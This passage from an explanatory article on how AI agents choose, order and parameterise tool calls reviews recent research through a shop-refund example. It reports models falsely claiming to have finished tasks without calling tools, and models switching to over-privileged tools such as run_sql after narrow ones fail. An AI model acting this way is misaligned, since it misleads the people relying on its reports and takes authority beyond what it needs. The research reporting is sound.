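| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

A set of four tools worked best for eight of the nine models. The paper reports a relative gain of 16.4% over the finest division, or about seven percentage points. Part of this gain may come from shorter sequences rather than easier choices. In one smart-home task, the agent needed eight calls with the finest tools but three with the four-tool set.

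Paschalides and colleagues also found that a model with 3.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) beat one with 20.9 billion when the small model had the better set of tools. But the larger model made errors in 55.6% of its runs, mostly because it wrote malformed calls, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size in general. It is also unclear whether four would be the best number for the large models that most companies use.

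Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives similar advice for those models. It suggests offering one tool that finds a free time and schedules a meeting, instead of separate tools that list users, list events and create events. In the shop, a single tool that takes an e-mail address and returns the customer's orders could replace `find_customer` and `get_order`. That would save a call and leave one fewer tool for a search to miss.

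Merging `check_policy` into `issue_refund` would make the refund tool enforce the rule itself, but the shop would then need a separate route for exceptions that the duty manager has approved. Merging everything into one `shop` tool would be a mistake, because the agent could still skip the check. Every call would also have the same name, so someone reading the list of calls would have to read the parameters to see which ones moved money.

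Overlapping tools cause trouble in a toolset of any size. Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong parameters, especially when tools have names as similar as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. *ToolLibGen* (2025) also reports that retrieval accuracy fell sharply as a library filled up with small, fragmented tools, but stayed high after similar ones were merged. When two similar tools are both needed, prefixing each name with its service, as in `asana_search` and `jira_search`, helps agents tell them apart.

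### What to put in descriptions and error messages

A tool's description has to help a search program find the tool and help the model decide whether to call it. If the description is poor, the tool may never reach the model. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), which describes PayPal's search system, warns that poorly described tools may turn up too rarely whatever the search method, and that the system cannot detect when this happens.

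Anthropic advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, and to spell out whatever they would otherwise take for granted. For the refund tool, that includes the rule and the side effect:

| | Description of `issue_refund` |
|---|---|
| Poor | Process refund. |
| Better | Pays a customer back for one order. Money leaves the shop's account at once. First call `check_policy` on the same order, and continue only if it allows the refund. To see whether a refund has already gone out, use `get_refund_status`. |

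The better version partly makes up for the gap in retrieval. Any search that returns `issue_refund` now also returns the name of the check, and an agent that can search can then look it up by name.

Error messages can also show an agent which tool supplies the data another tool needs. If the agent calls `get_order` with an e-mail address, "Error 400" doesn't show it how to fix the call. A better message would be "`customer_id` must be a number. Use `find_customer` to get it from an e-mail address." Anthropic recommends specific corrections over error codes.

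### Wrong choices and how they show

| Error | Example in the shop | What the trajectory contains |
|---|---|---|
| A similar but wrong tool | The agent calls `issue_credit`, which gives a voucher. | A valid call and a successful result, but of the wrong kind, such as a voucher code instead of a refund reference. |
| An invented tool | The agent calls `refund_order`, which doesn't exist. | A name that isn't on the list, followed by an error. |
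| No tool where one was needed | The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way. | A statement in the answer with no call behind it. |
| A powerful general tool instead of a narrow one | The agent looks up the order with `run_sql`, which can read and change the whole database. | A successful call and the right information. Only a comparison with the other available tools reveals the problem. |

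When an agent chooses the wrong tool, a developer should first check whether the right one was in the model's context at that point. If it was missing, the search was at fault, but models also choose wrongly when the right tool is available. In *HumanMCP*, this happened in roughly 10% to 15% of cases where the shortlist of ten contained the right tool.

Calls to invented tools are the easiest error to catch because the harness can't run them. Missing calls are harder to catch because the run ends normally with a plausible answer. In the single-tool version of MCP-GRANITE, 28.2% of runs had no tool call. Some models claimed to have finished the job, while others fell back on tool names memorised in training.

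*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models use tools more powerful than a task needs. Each of its 544 scenarios offered three narrow tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes failed temporarily, for example because of a connection error. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool without first trying all three narrow ones in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

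GPT-5.2 was more likely to choose a powerful tool after narrower ones failed. It started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it switched to one after a single narrow tool failed, and in 35 it switched after two failed. The standard is strict, since an engineer might also try something else after two failures. Still, the agent took on more authority because of errors unrelated to authority.

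*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and found that stating each tool's level of privilege in its description cut needless use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant details in the same format did not reduce it. In the best case, combining privilege labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool raised the share of scenarios that the agent completed without a risky tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. The agent still didn't manage this in nearly half the scenarios, so if the refund agent never needs `run_sql`, the shop shouldn't offer it.

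## Putting the calls in order

Once the model has the right tools, it still has to put the calls in order. In the refund example, only three of the 120 possible orders give each tool the inputs it needs, and the shop's rule allows only one of those. All three orders, and the run that skips the policy check, end with a paid refund and a message to the customer, so only one of the four sequences that reach this outcome follows the rule.

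A search program that ranks tools by relevance doesn't give the model the order in which to call them. *SkillGraph* (2026) compares such rankings with the correct sequences in API-Bank, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. It uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Every ranking by meaning scored below zero, and the worst scored −0.433, so the rankings tended to put later steps first. This is probably because a request most resembles its last steps. For example, "Refund the customer" is closer to `issue_refund` than to `find_customer`.

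*SkillGraph* takes the order from records of earlier runs instead. In those records, for example, successful agents consistently looked up the supported currencies before they converted an amount. An agent could also learn bad habits from these records. If earlier refund agents often skipped the policy check and still succeeded, the shorter sequence would look normal.

### One call at a time

In the simplest method, the model chooses one call, reads the result, and then chooses the next. The usual form of this loop comes from ReAct, a 2022 method in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning before each call. In the shop, the model might write that it needs a customer number, call `find_customer`, read "4471", and write that it can now fetch the order.

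*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes this as still a common default for individual tool calls. Current agents follow it less strictly. They can request several independent calls in one turn, and many first divide a large task into parts, then work through each part step by step.

The advantage is that each choice can use everything the agent has learned so far. If `find_customer` returns two accounts, the model sees this before it fetches an order. The drawback is that every step needs another model turn, in which the model rereads the whole conversation. Xu and colleagues add that a strictly sequential method can't run independent calls at the same time, and that early wrong decisions accumulate over the run.

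### Writing the whole plan first

In the plan-then-execute method, the model writes all the calls before the harness runs any of them. Where a call needs a value that nobody has yet, the model writes a placeholder for the result of an earlier call. The refund plan would be:

1. `find_customer` with the e-mail address on the complaint
2. `get_order` with result 1
3. `check_policy` with result 2
4. `issue_refund` with result 2
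5. `send_message` with result 4 and a text

The harness runs the list and fills in the placeholders. The model then reads the results and writes its answer. This takes two model turns instead of six, and it lets a person or program inspect the sequence before any money moves.

But suppose `check_policy` returns "refund not allowed". That is a normal result, so the harness continues to step 4 and pays the refund. Many systems let the model write a new plan when a call fails, but this call succeeded. A plan with every step in the right order can still break the rule unless it includes a condition on step 4 or the model gets a turn after step 3.

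### Running independent calls together

A list forces an order even on calls that don't depend on each other. LLMCompiler, from 2023, instead has the model write a dependency graph, which links each call to the calls whose results it needs. A scheduler then starts every call as soon as its inputs are ready.

Suppose an agent has to look up rooms at three hotels and then book one. Each tool call takes 2 seconds and each model turn takes 4.

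| Method | Model turns | Time for model turns | Time for tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 5 | 20 s | 8 s | 28 s |
| Three look-ups in one turn, then the booking | 3 | 12 s | 4 s | 16 s |
| Dependency graph | 2 | 8 s | 4 s | 12 s |

A model that makes one call at a time needs a turn for each of the four calls and another for its final answer. With a graph, it needs only two turns, one to write the graph and one to answer. The three look-ups run together in 2 seconds, and the booking takes another 2. For *n* hotels, making one call at a time takes 6*n* + 10 seconds, or 70 seconds for ten hotels, while the graph still takes 12. In practice, the graph would save slightly less, because writing a whole graph takes the model longer than writing a single call.

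The graph works only if the agent can state in advance how to choose among the results. "Book the cheapest room with breakfast" is a rule a program can apply. If the choice depends on deciding which cancellation terms are reasonable, the model has to read the results first, so the agent needs the third turn and takes 16 seconds.

The refund example shows a more serious problem. `check_policy` and `issue_refund` both need only the order as input. A scheduler that uses only data dependencies will start them together, so the money leaves the shop's account while the policy check is still running. A model that takes one step at a time might break the rule that the check comes first, but this scheduler always breaks it. To prevent this, someone has to add a link from the check to the refund and a condition that the refund runs only if the check allows it.

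### Searching over branches

All of these methods commit to one sequence. In a search, the model proposes several next steps, scores them, follows the most promising and goes back if it reaches a dead end. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, is the best-known version for language models.

An agent can easily go back if the steps exist only as text, but going back is harder when its tools have side effects. If the refund agent tries two branches and both include `issue_refund`, the customer gets the money twice. Search is safe only for read-only calls, calls that the agent can fully undo, or calls in a simulation. Xu and colleagues describe ARTIS, a system that explores risky actions in an internal simulator before the agent commits to them. The result depends on how well the simulator matches the real tools.

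Search also uses a lot of tokens. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompting strategies on planning tasks. The more elaborate ones used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as asking for a plan directly, with no clear gain. Tree of Thoughts used at least ten times as many, and strategies that used fewer tokens did as well or better.

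### Writing a program that makes the calls

The model can also write a short program and let the harness run it. CodeAct, from 2024, helped make this approach popular. For the refund, the program might be:

```
customer = find_customer(complaint_email)
order = get_order(customer)
if check_policy(order) == "allowed":
    reference = issue_refund(order)
    send_message(reference, "We have refunded your order.")
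else:
    stop("The policy does not allow a refund.")
```

A program can contain conditions and loops, so it can express what the plain list above could not. The rule is also a line of code that someone can check before the program runs. The harness doesn't have to send every intermediate result to the model, which saves tokens when a call returns thousands of rows and the program needs only their total.

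This resembles a workflow, except that the model writes the program during the run. The model can leave out the `if`, and the program then pays without any check. It can also misjudge what a tool returns. If `find_customer` returns two accounts and the program takes the first, the program makes the payment before the model gets another turn to review that choice. Otani and colleagues cite Anthropic's programmatic tool calling and Cloudflare's Codemode as examples of current products that let a model batch its calls in code.

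### How far ahead to plan

Otani and colleagues also tested whether deciding one call at a time is worth the extra cost. Their study, published in May 2026 at CAIS, a conference on AI agents, covers 3,044 questions that an agent answers by looking things up in databases or documents. One example is whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company. Answering that takes four calls: one to find Google, two to find Instagram and its parent company, and one to compare the two companies.

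Four models answered every question three times with each method. In the step-by-step method, the model chose one call, read the result and chose the next. In the full-plan method, it wrote the whole sequence first and revised the remaining calls only if one failed, for instance by returning nothing. Otherwise the prompts, tools and worked examples were the same. The agents had 27 tools for the KQA Pro questions, seven for GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ, and two for HotpotQA.

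Four models and five sets of questions gave 20 comparisons. Step-by-step planning was more accurate in nine and less accurate in eleven, but the difference was under four percentage points in 17. The table gives two typical results, then the largest difference in each direction.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, step by step |
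|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| WebQSP, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.1% | 72.9% | 7,092 | 22,391 |
| GraphQ, Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 16,021 | 55,958 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Step-by-step planning used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens. Much of that input is repeated text, which providers usually charge less for, so the costs would differ by less than the token counts do. Of the two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini also produced more output when planning step by step, while Gemini 3 Flash produced less.

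Otani and colleagues measured the longest chain of dependent calls in each task and the average number of calls that could run side by side. Accuracy generally fell as either increased, but mostly by about the same amount for both methods, so step-by-step planning had no clear extra advantage on long or branching tasks. Making the tools less forgiving, for example by requiring the exact name of a database field, didn't give it a consistent advantage either.

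Gemini 3 Flash did much worse when it worked step by step, partly because it kept repeating calls. On GraphQ, it repeated an identical call in 35.8% of questions, compared with 0.0% when it planned in full. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing a complete new plan makes a model reconsider its approach, while a model choosing only the next call tends to repeat itself. A harness that blocks identical calls might reduce this difference.

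For look-ups like these, writing the full plan first is a sensible default. But every tool in the study only read information, and the agent revised its plan only when a call failed. A refund agent built the same way would ignore a negative result from a policy check, because the call itself had succeeded. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks and expect step-by-step planning to remain useful where the agent has to explore.

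### Ordering errors with realistic tools

Choosing plausible tools is easier than arranging them into a sequence that works. *DisasterBench* (2026) tested 14 models with five planning methods, scoring separately whether they chose the right tools and whether the whole plan was exactly right, including inputs and dependencies. The second score was lower for every model with every method, and for Llama-3.3-70B the difference reached 22.3 percentage points. Some difference is inevitable because the second test is stricter, and requiring an exact match can reject a valid alternative plan. Still, a developer who checks only which tools an agent called will overestimate how often its plans work.

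*RecToolBench* (2026), which covers product recommendations and similar tasks, analyses GPT-5.4's errors in a setting that requires several rounds of tool use. Dependency failures were the most common, at 54.1%. This category includes both calling a tool before the information it needs is available and skipping a required intermediate check. A tool will often return an error in the first case but may not in the second. The agent failed to find the right item in 53.6% of cases, often after a plausible series of calls. The categories overlap, so one early mistake may account for both failures.

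*GNNVerifier* (2026) separates two kinds of wrong link between calls. Some links are impossible because the first tool's output doesn't fit the second tool's input. Others fit but are wrong for the request. In the shop, for example, the agent might put a voucher code into `send_message` where the refund reference should go. Both are text, so the call succeeds and the customer receives the wrong code. The verifier, a separate model that examines the plan as a graph and proposes local repairs, reduced both kinds of error and added many steps that the original plans had left out.

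Some of the checks an agent should make aren't enforced by its tools or written down as rules. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) gives an example from finance, where an agent should confirm that two figures cover the same fiscal period and use the same currency before calculating with them. The calculator accepts the figures even if they don't match. A small model that calculated too early produced a fluent report with a wrong answer. The paper proposes giving the agent a rough, layered order for its calls, without working out every dependency, and correcting mistakes locally as they appear.

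Passing a value from one call to the next seems to be the easier part. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors in values taken from earlier results than in values the model had to extract from the user's request. This is compatible with GPT-5.4's high rate of dependency failures, because an agent can copy every value correctly and still skip a check that returns no value that later calls need.

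### The dispute over whether language models can plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has been the best-known critic of the idea that language models can plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that agents confuse acting with planning. A model's ability to call a tool doesn't show that its series of calls will lead to the desired result.

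They argue that a language model can't be working through a problem in a principled way, because it takes the same time to produce its next token whether the problem is easy or hard. They believe it instead retrieves something that resembles plans from its training data. If so, changing the names in a problem should make it do worse, even though the logic is the same. They also argue that a model can't reliably find the mistakes in its own plans. When GPT-4 reviewed its own solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle, it did worse than without review because it rejected some correct answers.

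They therefore propose that the model should only suggest plans and an outside verifier should test them. If the verifier finds a mistake, the model gets the criticism and tries again. Any plan that passes is correct, at least according to the verifier's description of the world.

Most of the early evidence came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems whose answers a program can check. In its Blocksworld problems, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. Mystery Blocksworld contains the same problems with misleading names for the actions and relations. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 34.6% of 600 Blocksworld problems and one of the 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of the first set and none of the second. A classical planner solves both versions equally well because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

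With up to 15 rounds of criticism from the outside verifier, the success rate rose to 82% in ordinary Blocksworld and 70% in a logistics problem. In Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%, because rejecting bad plans doesn't help much if the model never suggests a good one.

Reasoning models write out a long line of thought before answering and can spend more time on harder problems, so the argument about constant time doesn't apply to them in the same way. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, or 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. On harder problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6% alone and 98.2% with a verifier.

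*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new problems in eight areas from a 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. A validation program checked every plan. Each problem also had a version in which random strings replaced all names.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
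|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the winners of the 2023 competition, and one of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Retrieval alone doesn't explain these results well. In four of the eight areas, Gemini often recognised the underlying puzzle despite the random names, so its training may have helped there. But in the four areas it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with the random names than with the original ones.

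The strongest claim, that language models can't plan, no longer holds for such models. But their plans still aren't guaranteed to be valid, and Corrêa and colleagues used an outside program to discard the invalid ones. Classical planners also need far less computing power, often solving a problem within seconds on one processor core. They did clearly better in some areas, such as planning the routes of planetary rovers, where the best planner solved 34 problems and Gemini solved 16.

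Names still matter for other models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names of relations in Blocksworld without changing anything else. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, and the model never declined to answer. Similarly, renaming a tool from `check_policy` to `proc_17` doesn't change the order in which calls can run, but it may make that order harder for a model to work out.

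### Pairing a model with a planner

When a model translates a request into PDDL for a classical planner, the translation is the weak point. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs translation errors. If the planner or validator reports a problem, a coordinating model chooses a specialised agent to fix it, such as one that corrects syntax. The system then runs the planner again, with a limit of four rounds.

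| PlanBench problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but added nothing for Gemini 3 Flash, which was already close to perfect. Without the planner, GPT-5.4's scores are surprisingly low. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6% without it on the same four sets, so the settings may explain part of the difference. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores for a set of problems varied by as much as 12 percentage points when it graded the same results three times.

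Adding a planner can make results worse. On difficult problems in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% alone to 68% with the planner, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20%. The planner also helped the strongest models little or not at all with scheduling meetings and trips, where the difficulty lies more in satisfying many constraints at once than in finding a long sequence.

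The coordinating model doesn't have to be large. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to choose the next repair, using only runs that had ended in a valid plan. Their system solved 94.9% of PlanBench problems, compared with 91.6% when GPT-5-mini chose the repairs and 97.8% when Gemini 3 Flash did. Choosing the repairs cost about $0.004 per problem with the trained model, $0.18 with GPT-5-mini and $0.06 with Gemini 3 Flash.

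### What puzzles show about tool calls

Putting five refund calls in order is unlikely to be too complicated for a model that can produce a valid plan of several hundred steps. The puzzle results are good evidence that leading models can keep track of long chains of dependencies, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do in the shop, because the two problems differ in several ways.

A puzzle fully describes the starting position and what each action requires. The refund agent has to discover the facts by calling tools, and an ordinary tool description may not mention the policy check. A puzzle's validator also rejects any plan that ignores a precondition, whereas the shop's refund tool pays out even if the agent hasn't checked the policy. A high puzzle score therefore shows that a model can follow stated preconditions when any violation counts as failure, but not whether it will look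 for a precondition that nobody has stated formally or respect one that the tool doesn't enforce.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues came closer to real tool use by giving agents the same problems in two forms. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, each with a hidden formal model that checked every action. In one form, the system read the full description and wrote a complete plan. In the other, it used tools, some that only inspected the situation and others that changed it. The run ended at the first action whose preconditions didn't hold.

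The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a plan, but only 40% when it acted through tools. Acting through tools wasn't inherently harder, because an agent had enough calls to fetch the full description, write the same plan and carry it out. Instead, agents changed things far more often than they checked the current state, and most failed runs ended with an action that wasn't possible at that point. Adding a memory of past mistakes or a second model as a critic didn't improve on plain ReAct.

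The four models included older, small ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so current leading models may do much better. The test was also stricter than most tools, which return an error and let the agent try again. But the comparison used the same models and tasks in both forms, so it shows that a model can be better at writing a correct plan than at acting.

Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of their attempts. Earlier, Valmeekam and colleagues had found that o1-preview correctly identified 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems and wrote a full but useless plan for 54%. A shop's agent also needs to recognise impossible tasks, because it should stop when a refund is forbidden. Its job is easier in one respect, because it can learn that it can't pay by calling `check_policy`, whereas a puzzle solver has to work out that no plan exists. If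 the agent skips that call, it loses this advantage.

The shop also cannot simply add the kind of verifier that Kambhampati recommends. Mangannavar and colleagues point out that ordinary tool use has no formal verifier, so developers judge success by other means, such as user satisfaction. The shop can still verify part of the sequence. A few lines of code could confirm that every refund follows a favourable policy check on the same order, but not that the lamp was broken or that the agent had refunded the order the customer meant.

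## Filling in parameters and passing results along

An agent can make the refund calls in the right order and still pay the wrong person, because each call also needs the right values in its parameters. A value can come from the request, an earlier result, a calculation, a default or the model's guess. In the good run, each one has a source that a reader of the trajectory can trace:

| Call | Value | Source |
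|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` | the e-mail address | The request. It is on the complaint. |
| `get_order` | 4471 | The result of `find_customer` |
| `check_policy` | order 9023 | The result of `get_order` |
| `issue_refund` | order 9023 | The result of `get_order` |
| `send_message` | RF-118 | The result of `issue_refund` |
| `send_message` | the text | The model writes it from the complaint and the earlier results. |

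This example needs no calculation or default, but it would if `issue_refund` also took an amount and a currency. If the parcel held three £20 glasses and two broke, the agent would have to work out £40, and the tool might default to pounds. The model guesses when a parameter is required and none of the other sources supplies it. A guess looks like any other value in the trajectory, because a tool call contains the value but not its source.

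### How the wrong person gets paid

Suppose the complaint gives only a name, Anna Reed, and a postcode. The shop has two customers called Anna Reed, so `find_customer` returns 4471 and 4417, and the agent picks 4417, the wrong one, without comparing postcodes. `get_order` returns her latest order, a mirror. `check_policy` shows that the rules allow refunds for mirrors damaged in transit, `issue_refund` refunds the mirror, and `send_message` sends her a message about the refund.

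All five calls succeed and run in the right sequence. The agent checks the policy on the same order it refunds, so a program that looks for a matching check before each refund would find nothing wrong.

In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested how often agents pick the right tool but apply it to the wrong record. They gave five models 60 office tasks involving people, documents and accounts that are easy to confuse. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but without a special check on the target record, they used the wrong one in 24% to 26% of runs. The tasks were deliberately confusing, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

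An agent can also start with the right record and use a wrong one later. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested eight models on workflows whose later steps refer back to something as "it" or "that account". Of the workflows that began with the right record, 18% later switched to a wrong one. In the 128 runs with at least three actions, the share of wrong records rose from 3% in the first two actions to 28% in the third.

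### Which errors a schema check can catch

A schema check can confirm that a call has every required parameter and that each value has the right type and is within any limits the developer has set. The table assumes that `issue_refund` takes an amount in pounds.

| Error | Example | How it shows | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | "customer 4471" where the tool needs a number | The tool returns an error. | Yes |
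| Wrong unit | 4500, meaning pence, for a £45 refund | The shop pays £4,500. | Only if the schema sets a maximum |
| Value from the wrong record | 4417 instead of 4471 | Every call succeeds. | No |
| Invented value | A made-up refund reference in the message | The customer gets a reference that doesn't exist. | No, if it has the usual form |
| Stale value | £45, although a colleague has since refunded £20 by phone | The shop pays £20 too much. | No |
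| Value cut off in a long result | The harness shows 50 of 200 orders, and the agent picks the latest of those. | The shop may refund an older order. | No |

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes another error that a schema check misses. An agent sometimes adds an optional parameter that nobody asked for, such as a limit on the number of results. The call usually works, but the agent sees only part of what the tool could have returned.

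Some error reports hide these differences. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) lists the seven error types of ToolScan, an earlier study. Four are invented tool names, wrong parameter names, wrong types and bad formatting, which software can catch automatically. All wrong values fall into one category, "incorrect argument values".

### How often each error happens

Models now rarely get the form of a call wrong. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on sets of artificial functions with random names. The models had to work out from the descriptions which function's output fitted which function's input. If a model supplied a wrong input, the function returned a random wrong number instead of reporting an error.

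Depending on the model, 67% to 81% of errors involved using a variable before any call had established its value. In another 18% to 33%, the correct value was available but the model used a wrong one. Invented functions accounted for at most 2.4% of any model's errors, and calls with the wrong number of inputs accounted for at most 0.9%. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions but only 15.0% of those that needed 20.

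GPT-5's success on the five-function tasks with confusable extra functions rose from 62.5% to 81.3% when each function also returned a list of all the values found so far. The list contained nothing new, so the model had been losing track of values it had already received. Two of the other models gained little or did slightly worse.

In the older *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), wrong and invented parameter values also far outnumbered invented parameter names. For GPT-4o, wrong values made up 15.5% of all errors, invented values 8.1% and invented names 0.2%. Most of its other errors were in choosing the tool.

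*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* found fewer errors in values carried forward from earlier results than in values taken from the request. When Qwen3-8B, a small model, called the right function, the error rates were 7.9% for values carried forward and 14.7% for values from the request. The tools were real travel services, where a name like `hotel_id` makes the link to an earlier result obvious. Many runs also stopped early, so the model never attempted some of the calls that needed earlier results.

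In long chains, one bad value can spoil many later steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had models compute MD5, a standard checksum, through a long sequence of dependent tool calls. Most failed runs went wrong because the model put a value in the wrong place or dropped or repeated a step, and arithmetic errors were rare. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) traces one 64-step run in which 19 steps failed because a value they needed was missing from the model's context, 26 failed because they used an earlier wrong answer, and none failed because of a new calculation error.

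### Training with partial credit

Developers can train a model to carry values forward by letting it attempt many sequences and scoring the attempts with a program. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration*, from March 2026, describes such a method in detail. In the symbols used earlier, it treats the parameters of a dependent call as a function of the earlier feedback:

*u*ₜ = φ(*f*₁, …, *f*ₜ₋₁)

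Here φ is the correct way to extract the value, such as taking the customer number from the result of `find_customer`. The model is not given φ and has to learn to approximate it. The formula covers data dependencies but not rule prerequisites such as the policy check.

The researchers built the training tasks backwards, from calls to requests:

1. They wrote over 100 templates, each listing a sequence of functions and the values that pass between them.
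2. They ran these sequences on live Booking.com services and stored more than 100,000 responses from 40 functions.
3. For each new task, a program goes through a template and picks a stored call for every step. If a step needs a value from an earlier response, the program considers only stored calls that used that value.
4. A language model writes a request that should lead to those calls. It also lists the parameters separately, so that a program can check them.
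5. A program replays the calls to confirm that they work.

In one such task, a traveller at a San Diego hotel wants to rent a car. The first call finds the hotel's coordinates, the second uses them to search for cars, and the third gets the price using the vehicle number and search key from that search.

An all-or-nothing reward would teach the model little. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes a five-step task only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time, and a score of zero doesn't show which step failed. The paper therefore uses a graduated reward with two equally weighted parts:

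*R* = ½ *R*(atomic) + ½ *R*(orch)

*R*(atomic) is the average score across calls. Half of a call's score depends on whether it runs. The other half depends on how it compares with the reference call, and is split equally among the right function, the right parameters and types, and an exact match on every value. *R*(orch) is the share of the required steps that the model made after all the steps they depend on. It is based only on the functions and their order, not the values.

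Applied to the four refund calls before the message, the reward would give these scores:

| Run | *R*(atomic) | *R*(orch) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong customer number from `get_order` onwards | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Policy check skipped | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Refund before the policy check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The run that pays the wrong customer scores 0.94. That score is still useful for training because the method compares attempts with one another, and the correct run scores higher. The last row is a problem because the model gets a full score for a run that breaks the shop's rule. To fix this, someone would have to add the missing link from the check to the refund, as with the scheduler described earlier.

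### What the training achieved

The main measure is turn accuracy, the share of all required turns that the model completed before its first mistake. The researchers first trained and tested the model on the same 100 requests, to see the most it could learn from the method. They then trained it on the generated tasks and tested it on 1,000 separate requests from ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of travel tasks.

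| Test | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Same 100 requests | 37.5% → 52.1% | 16.7% → 33.8% |
| 1,000 separate requests, best setting | 34.4% → 36.4% | 13.4% → 27.1% |

For the stronger model, most of the gain disappeared on new requests. Only one of its ten training settings beat the untrained model, so the two-point gain is weak evidence. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate correct sequences, without any reward, made it slightly worse. Adding more examples per template didn't consistently help, and the paper suggests that a wider variety of templates would.

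Both parts of the reward were necessary. On the 100 requests, Qwen3-8B reached 32.2% with *R*(atomic) alone and 37.5% with *R*(orch) alone, and neither score beat the untrained model. During training with *R*(orch) alone, about 90% of its calls ran but only about 52% matched the reference, because the model had learned to make working calls in the right order but often with the wrong values.

Some of the skill carried over to other tools. On web search and memory tasks from another benchmark, BFCL, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 10.5% to 16.1%, although its score on multi-turn conversations fell from 41.6% to 40.2%.

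### Training on thousands of simulated services

In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on a much larger scale. They generated 8,172 simulated MCP services with 64,755 tools, and combined small tasks into 11,884 long ones with a median of 20 parts. Each long task has a graph that shows how its parts depend on one another and which records in different services refer to the same person or thing. The services' databases also contain distracting records, so a model can't succeed by taking the first customer it finds.

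The reward depends on what changed in the databases and files and on what the tools returned, so the model doesn't have to follow a reference sequence. A refund to the wrong Anna Reed would earn nothing for that part of the task, if the check looks at which account received the money.

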